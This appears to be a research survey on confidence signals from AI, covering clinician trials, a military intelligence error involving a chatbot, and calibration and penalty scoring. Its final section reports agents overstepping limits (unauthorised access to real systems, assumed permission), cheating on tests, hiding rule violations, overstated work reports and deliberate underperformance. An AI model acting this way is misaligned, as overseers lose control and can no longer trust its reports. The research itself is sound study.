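These differences are large but should be treated with caution. Hall's article gives the new system's sensitivity as 95% in one place and 93% in another, and it does not give the number of readers or mammograms. The negative predictive values also show that cancer was far more common in the test than in ordinary screening. Fewer than 1 in 100 women at a typical screening have cancer, so even a reader who missed 40% of cancers would be right in more than 99% of negative results. A value of 66% is possible only if a large share of the test cases were cancers. Radiologists who know or sense that cancer is common in a test may read mammograms differently from those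 at a clinic.

A reader can detect more cancers just by recalling more women. The researchers found no significant difference in specificity, the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly clears, but a small study could easily miss one. Readers' overall ability to separate cancers from healthy cases did not differ significantly either. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger reader studies and tests in more diverse populations are needed.

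### What doctors did with probabilities and warning lights

The clearest recent evidence that reliability signals help doctors comes from a randomised trial with 72 physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave the physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and deliberately included a serious error in the advice for three of them. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the second group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

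The traffic light was based on the average rating from three language models of different families, not on ChatGPT's own confidence, so an error that all three shared could have produced a green light. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

Other experiments suggest that a confidence score alone can make doctors rely on an AI more or less. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores increased the clinicians' trust but also led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the AI. The clinicians all saw the versions of the display in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected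 the comparison.

Radiologists in an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made the opposite error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) recounts that many overrode the AI's confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though the researchers had told them that its probabilities were well calibrated. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) adds that the radiologists also erred by ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If a doctor and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, but a calibrated probability does not show the doctor how much of the AI's evidence is new.

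Uncertainty scores also failed to prevent overreliance in a small study of blood-cell images. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw the scores beside the model's predictions and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining where the uncertainty came from generally raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, though the effect was mixed in one of the three case categories.

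Some studies measure trust or speed, which can improve without any benefit to patients. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports that displaying the uncertainty raised nine physicians' trust in AI outlines of the disease on MRI scans from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut their average review time from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the outlines were accurate enough to justify the extra trust.

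Even statistically significant gains in accuracy can be small. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* measured how well radiologists separated women who needed recall from those who did not, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The radiologists scored 83.0 unaided, 84.0 with AI and 84.3 in a scenario that used the AI only in uncertain cases. The AI alone scored 85.9.

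A doctor may also read an image correctly but let a wrong AI estimate influence the treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* showed trainee radiologists wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the right diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. An experiment that scored only the diagnosis would have missed this harm.

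### What doctors did with lists and missing answers

Lists of possible diagnoses have helped some specialists. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists either a single suggested diagnosis or a set of possible ones for recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Sets led to more accurate diagnoses, improving accuracy by about half a standard deviation in complex cases and two-thirds among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. The study shows that doctors can use a good list, but because the researchers simulated the AI's advice, it doesn't show whether a real classifier would produce lists that good.

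Lists can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested several formats for a language model's advice in 2,020 assessments by radiologists (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Step-by-step reasoning worked best, while a list of alternative diagnoses increased the risk that radiologists would follow incorrect suggestions, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. These lists came from a language model and had no conformal guarantee. Doctors might not notice the difference, because they routinely draw up lists of alternatives themselves.

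Estimates of the benefits of deferral usually assume that doctors treat a deferred case as they would a case without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this assumption with clinicians whose AI withheld some of its predictions. Withholding predictions offset part of the harm that inaccurate ones did to treatment decisions. However, the clinicians missed more diagnoses and undertreated more patients than they did without AI. Patients could have several conditions at once, and clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The operators in Ohio in 2003 similarly took the silence of their alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

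The clinicians who did worse had no previous experience of AI, so training might help. The wording of the message may also matter. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an experiment on a wildlife conservation task, found that telling people the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their accuracy. A medical system could display "no opinion on pneumonia" instead of leaving the line blank, though this would need its own test.

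### Monitoring many cases at once

A doctor who sees one case at a time has little chance of noticing a gradual decline in an AI's accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting it, since they can track the AI's results over many patients. If a hospital checked an AI's results against 50 confirmed diagnoses, it would expect to find about two errors if the AI were still 96% accurate, and about 20 if its accuracy had fallen to 60%.

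Confirming diagnoses takes time. A quicker way to check the AI is to watch for changes in how often it reports a disease, but the heart-sound experiment shows how this could fail. In each of four successive groups, five of every ten recordings were abnormal. The AI labelled six, seven, six and then five of every ten as abnormal, so its total for the last group was correct even though it had misclassified every recording in that group.

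## How language models express confidence to the people who rely on them

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the American military planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that its author had used a chatbot. The language model behind a chatbot can write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the people who rely on it need some other sign of how likely an answer is to be wrong.

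### From the chatbot to the aircraft

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account of an analyst at Special Operations Command who entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

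Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials caught the error. According to the passages of CNN's article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more deeply into the report just before the operation and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

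Much about the incident is not public, including whether the chatbot expressed any doubt, whether the analyst noticed any, and whether the report contained a warning. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, adds that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), and their letter refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination, a plausible falsehood made up by a model.

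There may never have been a confidence signal in this incident, so it isn't evidence that one failed, but it shows how many steps a signal would have had to pass through intact.

### How a qualification disappears

A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can look at the scan again. The analyst, as the chatbot's operator, could similarly have compared its answer with the manifest. But the officers planning the interception had only the report, so they could take account of a doubt only if someone had written it down. This invented example shows how a doubt could disappear along the way:

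| Step | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | "The part number may match a centrifuge component, but I could not confirm the maker" | Nothing yet |
| Analyst's notes | "Part number matches centrifuge component" | The word "may" and the missing confirmation |
| Formatted report | "Vessel is carrying centrifuge components" | The fact that the claim rests on a part number |
| Planning brief | "Ship with nuclear cargo" | Any other use the part might have |

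Each change is small and requires no dishonesty. The format can also make an answer seem more certain than the evidence justifies. Ynet describes the standard report as a document that military decision-makers are used to trusting, so an unchecked answer in that format may look like a checked one. Formatting the report with AI adds another step where a word like "may" can get lost.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to pass on the uncertainty behind their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. Intelligence agencies already have conventions for expressing doubt. For example, a 2015 US directive on analytic standards defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. But an analyst who relies on a chatbot can choose the right word only if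 the chatbot gives a usable indication of how sure to be.

The senators want standards to ensure that no circulated intelligence contains errors generated by AI, which no standard can guarantee. A more achievable rule would require each claim to carry its source and confidence, such as "cargo identified by AI, not confirmed". With that label, the planners would at least have known which sentence to check. The rule would probably have to apply across agencies, since different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, according to US officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

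Even if a confidence figure is preserved, it does not show how old the underlying data are. On the first day of the same war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating reports that outdated data in a targeting system were the likely cause. A system's data can justify a high confidence figure even when those data are no longer accurate, so readers also need to know how old the data are.

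### Four sources of a confidence signal

The first source is the probabilities a language model calculates as it writes. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This measures how likely the model is to produce a particular wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. Suppose a model asked for a birthday would write "14 March" 40% of the time, "March 14" 35% of the time and "3 May" 25% of the time. The most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, although the model gives that date 75%. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with such differences in wording in 2024 by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how much the answers varied.

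Users can also gauge a model's confidence by asking the same question several times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would realise that the model was guessing, but a user who asked once would see a single precise date. Agreement is less informative than disagreement because comparing answers cannot reveal an error they share, as with satellite measurements. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so two of its answers could easily have matched, although the right answer is 1.

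A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number need not match the token probabilities or the agreement among repeated answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But later training can distort their confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this to training that rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and to fine-tuning that makes the token probabilities more extreme.

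Finally, a model can express doubt in ordinary language, either by hedging with words such as "I think" or "probably" or by being less specific. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a better answer about Kalai's birthday than any exact date. Hedges need no extra software, but readers may disagree about what "probably" means.

Developers can combine signals such as token probabilities and repeated answers, or have a second model judge the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) presents a set of such methods. Users see token probabilities and repeated answers only if someone builds a display for them. A percentage or hedge in the text can be copied into a report along with the answer, but anyone who edits the text can delete it.

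### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In symbols, the error is the sum of (nᵦ/N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ| over all groups, where nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

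| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 0.0 |

The expected calibration error is 10.5 percentage points. Most of it comes from the answers with 95% confidence, which a busy reader is least likely to check.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a low calibration error, meaning a small gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, doesn't make a model truthful. A model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence gets a perfect score, while one that is always right but states 0% confidence gets the worst possible score.

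In 2025, all reported accuracies on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, were below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. A model that got 15% of the questions right while stating 90% confidence would have an error of 75 percentage points. The test's designers wanted questions that top models would fail, so the result probably exaggerates how overconfident the models were on everyday questions.

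### Why tests reward guessing

Some errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays don't follow patterns the way spelling does, so a model can't work out a birthday it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. This holds even if every statement in the data is true.

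Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". The researchers argue that this happens too rarely because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday. Developers use these scores to choose and adjust their models, so they favour models that guess.

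Nine of the ten influential tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer with factual errors can score 5 or 6, but an answer that doesn't help the user solve the problem can score only 3 or 4, and a grader might well put "I don't know" in that lower group.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the effect with two of the company's models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

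| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini comes first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

### A penalty that makes honesty pay

The proposed repair is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the rule in the question. The test-setter first chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

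p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile if the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The two pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence p is above the threshold t.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60% it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. Applying the rule to the two OpenAI models gives these totals per 100 questions:

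| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

A penalty of only 0.05 points would have put the more cautious model ahead. But neither model had instructions about a penalty, so the lower rows don't show how well either could have adapted to one.

The 2026 article tested how models respond when they are told the rule. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and got 16.0% right. When instructed to guess, it left 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini. The roughly 62 extra answers per 100 questions included about 6 right ones and 56 wrong ones. The model had therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which is good evidence that it had a usable signal of its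 own uncertainty.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answered each question twice, and if it then judged the two answers inconsistent, it gave no answer. The published scores imply these changes:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% to 61% | 28% to 9% | 1% to 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% to 42% | 44% to 14% | 7% to 44% |
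| Grok 4 | 49% to 36% | 47% to 15% | 4% to 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% to 34% | 30% to 20% | 33% to 46% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

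These results support the claim about incentives, but they don't show that changing the tests would change the models people use. Developers can already penalise errors in their own training. OpenAI released a model that declined to answer half the questions in SimpleQA even though this slightly lowered its accuracy, so the pressure to do well on leaderboards cannot be overwhelming. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, and the analyst who asked about the ship's cargo probably didn't either.

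### Progress since the proposal

Some tests and developers now penalise errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same principle in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored just above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Much of this large improvement may come from knowing more facts rather than from better judgement about when to answer. Claude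 Fable 5.1 got 67% right, which with a score of 43 implies about 24% wrong and only about 9% unanswered. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered about 70% wrongly instead of leaving them unanswered.

Artificial Analysis calls that last figure the hallucination rate. In its more recent results, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a rate of 4%, so a leading model can decline nearly all the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining almost everything. In the earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

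The four models in the 2026 article did worse under stricter penalties. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, even though the instructions stated the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Newer models have replaced them since the researchers ran the test in February 2026, and a net score at a 50% confidence threshold doesn't show whether the newer models would do better at a 90% threshold.

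### How readers respond to hedges

A well-calibrated hedge helps only if it changes what the reader does. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The improvement seemed to come from participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

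This suggests that small differences in wording matter, which is a problem for official reports because they normally leave out the first person. If an analyst changed "I'm not sure, but this may be a centrifuge part" to "The part's identity is unclear", the sentence would still express doubt, but readers might give it less weight.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. Readers who saw the model's normal explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, readers' confidence came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at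 telling right answers from wrong ones.

The model in that experiment contained useful evidence about its own errors, but its default wording did not convey it. Changing the wording alone fixed this. However, the participants were judging answers to test questions and had little besides the wording to judge by. An expert with access to the original documents might rely less on the wording, or might be too busy to check anything else.

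More recent research suggests that some users would not respond even to a clear warning. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from Wharton, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A clearer warning will do little for these users, because they already know what it would tell them. Defense One also reports a February paper from Princeton, which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives users false confidence in what they already believe. An analyst who suspects a ship of carrying weapons parts could then get a wrong answer and be more confident in it.

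Stronger signals may work better than words alone. In a medical trial, physicians reasoned better when they could see a traffic-light rating beside ChatGPT's advice for each case. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for people who receive a chatbot's conclusions second-hand.

### Is hedging everything useless?

If a cautious developer made a chatbot hedge every answer, users would soon ignore the hedges, which would give no clue to which answers are wrong. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and it hedges all 100. A user with time to check 30 would have to choose them at random and would find about 6 of the errors.

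Now suppose the chatbot hedges only 30 answers, and 16 of those are wrong. A hedged answer is then wrong 53% of the time, and an unhedged one about 6%. This difference makes the hedges useful, because the user can find 16 of the 20 errors by checking only the 30 hedged answers.

Scoring with penalties doesn't reward blanket caution either. A model that declines every question scores 0, but it would score more by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold, provided that confidence is accurate. However, graders can mark a response only as right, wrong or a refusal. They would have to treat "I would guess 14 March" as a plain answer or a refusal, although for many users it would be more helpful than either. Kalai and colleagues say they would like tests to cover such hedged answers.

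When a chatbot declines to answer, it applies a confidence threshold chosen by the developer or stated in the question, whereas an answer with a calibrated probability lets readers apply their own. A 70% chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components could be enough to ask a second analyst to check the manifest, but not enough to board the ship.

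## How AI agents report their own failures and unexpected findings

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. It may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at its work, so a stated confidence in its final answer tells the operator little about what happened on the way. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete unused accounts from a test database. The operator might need these messages:

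- Before the work: "Does 'unused' mean no login for one year or for two?"
- During the work: "You described this as a test database, but it contains orders from this morning."
- After the work: "I deleted 400 accounts but skipped the backup you asked for."

An agent could be perfectly calibrated about whether its code runs and still send none of them.

### When a coding agent stops to ask

The best data on agents' questions come from the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people used Claude Code, its programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons:

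| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
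| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly a third of the interruptions, people interrupted to supply context or corrections. Claude could perhaps have asked for some of that information, but the study doesn't show how often. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

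People changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people can interrupt only when they notice a problem. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

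### What a question costs

An agent should ask its operator a question if the chance that its assumption is wrong, multiplied by the time a wrong assumption would waste, exceeds the time the operator needs to answer. If an answer takes 5 minutes and a wrong assumption would waste an hour, the agent should ask when the chance of being wrong is above 1 in 12, or about 8%. If the mistake would take 100 hours to repair, the threshold falls below 0.1%.

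Asking is also more disruptive when no one is there to answer. An agent that stops at 10 p.m. and gets its answer at 8 a.m. loses ten hours, unless it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Many agents asking at once could also create a backlog, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

Agents find it hard to judge which questions are worth asking. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Another method writes several versions of a program and asks about differences in how they behave, but many of its questions are unnecessary. *CONTRA* proposes keeping only the questions whose answers would change the program. With a limit of five questions, this approach best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones for all four agents tested.

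Developers can also train a system to ask clarifying questions. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) trained one small model to detect vague programming requests and another to write questions about them. After the user replies, the detector checks the request again. This could catch the ambiguous word "unused" in the database example, but it would not catch the live orders, because they don't make the request itself unclear.

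### Evidence that did not fit the briefing

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and an operator who knew about the mismatch could have ended the test.

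One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, saw plenty of evidence that it was dealing with real systems. Anthropic later showed each result from the run separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified evidence as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real. At one point it wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step it decided that the internet was probably simulated.

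The same model could therefore recognise the evidence when it had no task in progress. Anthropic calls the failure biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified its actions. The researchers also replayed the run, pausing it at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The share later fell to about 15%, then to nearly zero for a long stretch. An operator who asked early would have received a much more useful answer than one who waited.

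Even when the model admitted doubt, it rarely changed what it did. When it conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the concession back in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate from 5% to 1–2% without any new evidence. The wording of the questions affected the answers, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

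The four incidents failed at different points between noticing a problem and getting help:

| Model | What it noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs of the real internet | It explained them away |
| Internal research model | Mixed signs, which it investigated at length | It concluded that the internet was a replica, but stopped when it later recognised a real company |
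| Claude Opus 4.7 | That its target was a real company | It assumed it had permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | That its task had become impossible | It tried to abort eight times, but the command did not work |

Opus 4.7 failed to ask whether it had permission. It usually said it was authorised, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that nobody had. The early Opus 4.6 tried to signal a problem, but a fault in the test software blocked the attempt, and the model then carried on by other means.

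### Giving an agent a way to report a problem

The internal research model behaved very differently when it could end the task. In replays, the researchers added a command for doing so if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it with a valid reason. The model always used the command within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. When the replay began later, when the model was already debating whether its surroundings were real, it used the command within ten turns in only 40% of cases.

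Agents without such an option may break a rule instead. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. The people who could grant an exception were away, so an agent that kept the rule had to stop and report that the task was unfinished. Agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document, and in 43.6% when they were instructed to persist and received automatic messages telling them to continue. They had nearly always seen the rule first, and their final reports often did not disclose the violation.

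In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether a reporting tool would lead AI agents to report faults instead of cheating. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty automatic checks, some of which rejected correct solutions. An agent could cheat by inserting the expected answers or altering the tests. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both.

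| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against cheating | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating altogether, and the agents solved about as many problems as before. Of their reports, 99.4% correctly identified a defect, but every problem in this comparison had one. Gomez ran the sound problems only without the tool, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would report defects that don't exist. That rate matters most if faulty tasks are rare.

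Training can also make a model more willing to stop. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it, but the company now considers removing the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, training with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. Nobody has measured the effect of penalising questions separately, but the episode shows that a developer can make a model more pleasant to use while removing training that helps it stop.

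### Work reports that overstate success

When an agent finishes a task, its own report is often the main account of what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated success. For example, one agent said it had fixed a database that was missing tables, but the code it had added to create them discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user discovered this only when the same errors came back. Once a user challenged a false claim, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's recorded working time.

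Some false reports are mistakes, but others leave out something the agent knew. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that nearly every agent that cheated on its tests knew what it was doing, but what agents told the user varied widely by model. In 43% of 681 cheating runs in *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents identified the shortcut they were using but presented it as a successful strategy.

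Newer models may be more open about conflicts in their tasks. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions on tasks in which the tests contradicted the instructions. Among agents that did not cheat, the share of reports flagged as mentioning the conflict rose from 55% for versions released before July 2026 to 87% for later ones. Agents that cheated mentioned it less often, in an estimated 51% of reports, compared with 83% for those that did not.

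Operators can generally trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) found nine final reports that conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. An operator with little time should therefore check claims of success first.

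### A second report with its own reward

An agent that knows it took a shortcut may hide it because training rewards answers that look successful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change that incentive:

1. The model answers a request, and training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. A further message asks for a "confession". The model must list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
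3. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.
4. That score affects only the confession. Admitting to a shortcut earns a reward and does not reduce the reward for the answer.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why training should reward honest confessions even if the model can fool the judge. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, training favours the trick. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick. If the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, the model gets more reward on average for confessing than for lying.

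OpenAI tested this by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. One request was for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and then admitted in its confession that it had not followed the instruction. As training continued, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers, but the rate at which the model admitted its failures rose to nearly 100%.

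The researchers also tried a confession-trained version of GPT-5 Thinking on tests designed to get it to cheat, make false statements or disobey instructions. On average, the model failed to comply and did not admit it in 4.4% of all its answers, including those that complied. It would have hidden about 9% of its failures if it had failed in half of its answers, but 44% if it had failed in only a tenth. An operator therefore can't work out from the average alone how likely a failure is to go unreported.

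Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction instead of saying it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which a model could deliberately answer badly to avoid a high score that would prevent its release. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. The researchers call most of these cases borderline, but an operator needs to know the reason, because deliberately wrong answers require a different response from those caused by a lack of ability.

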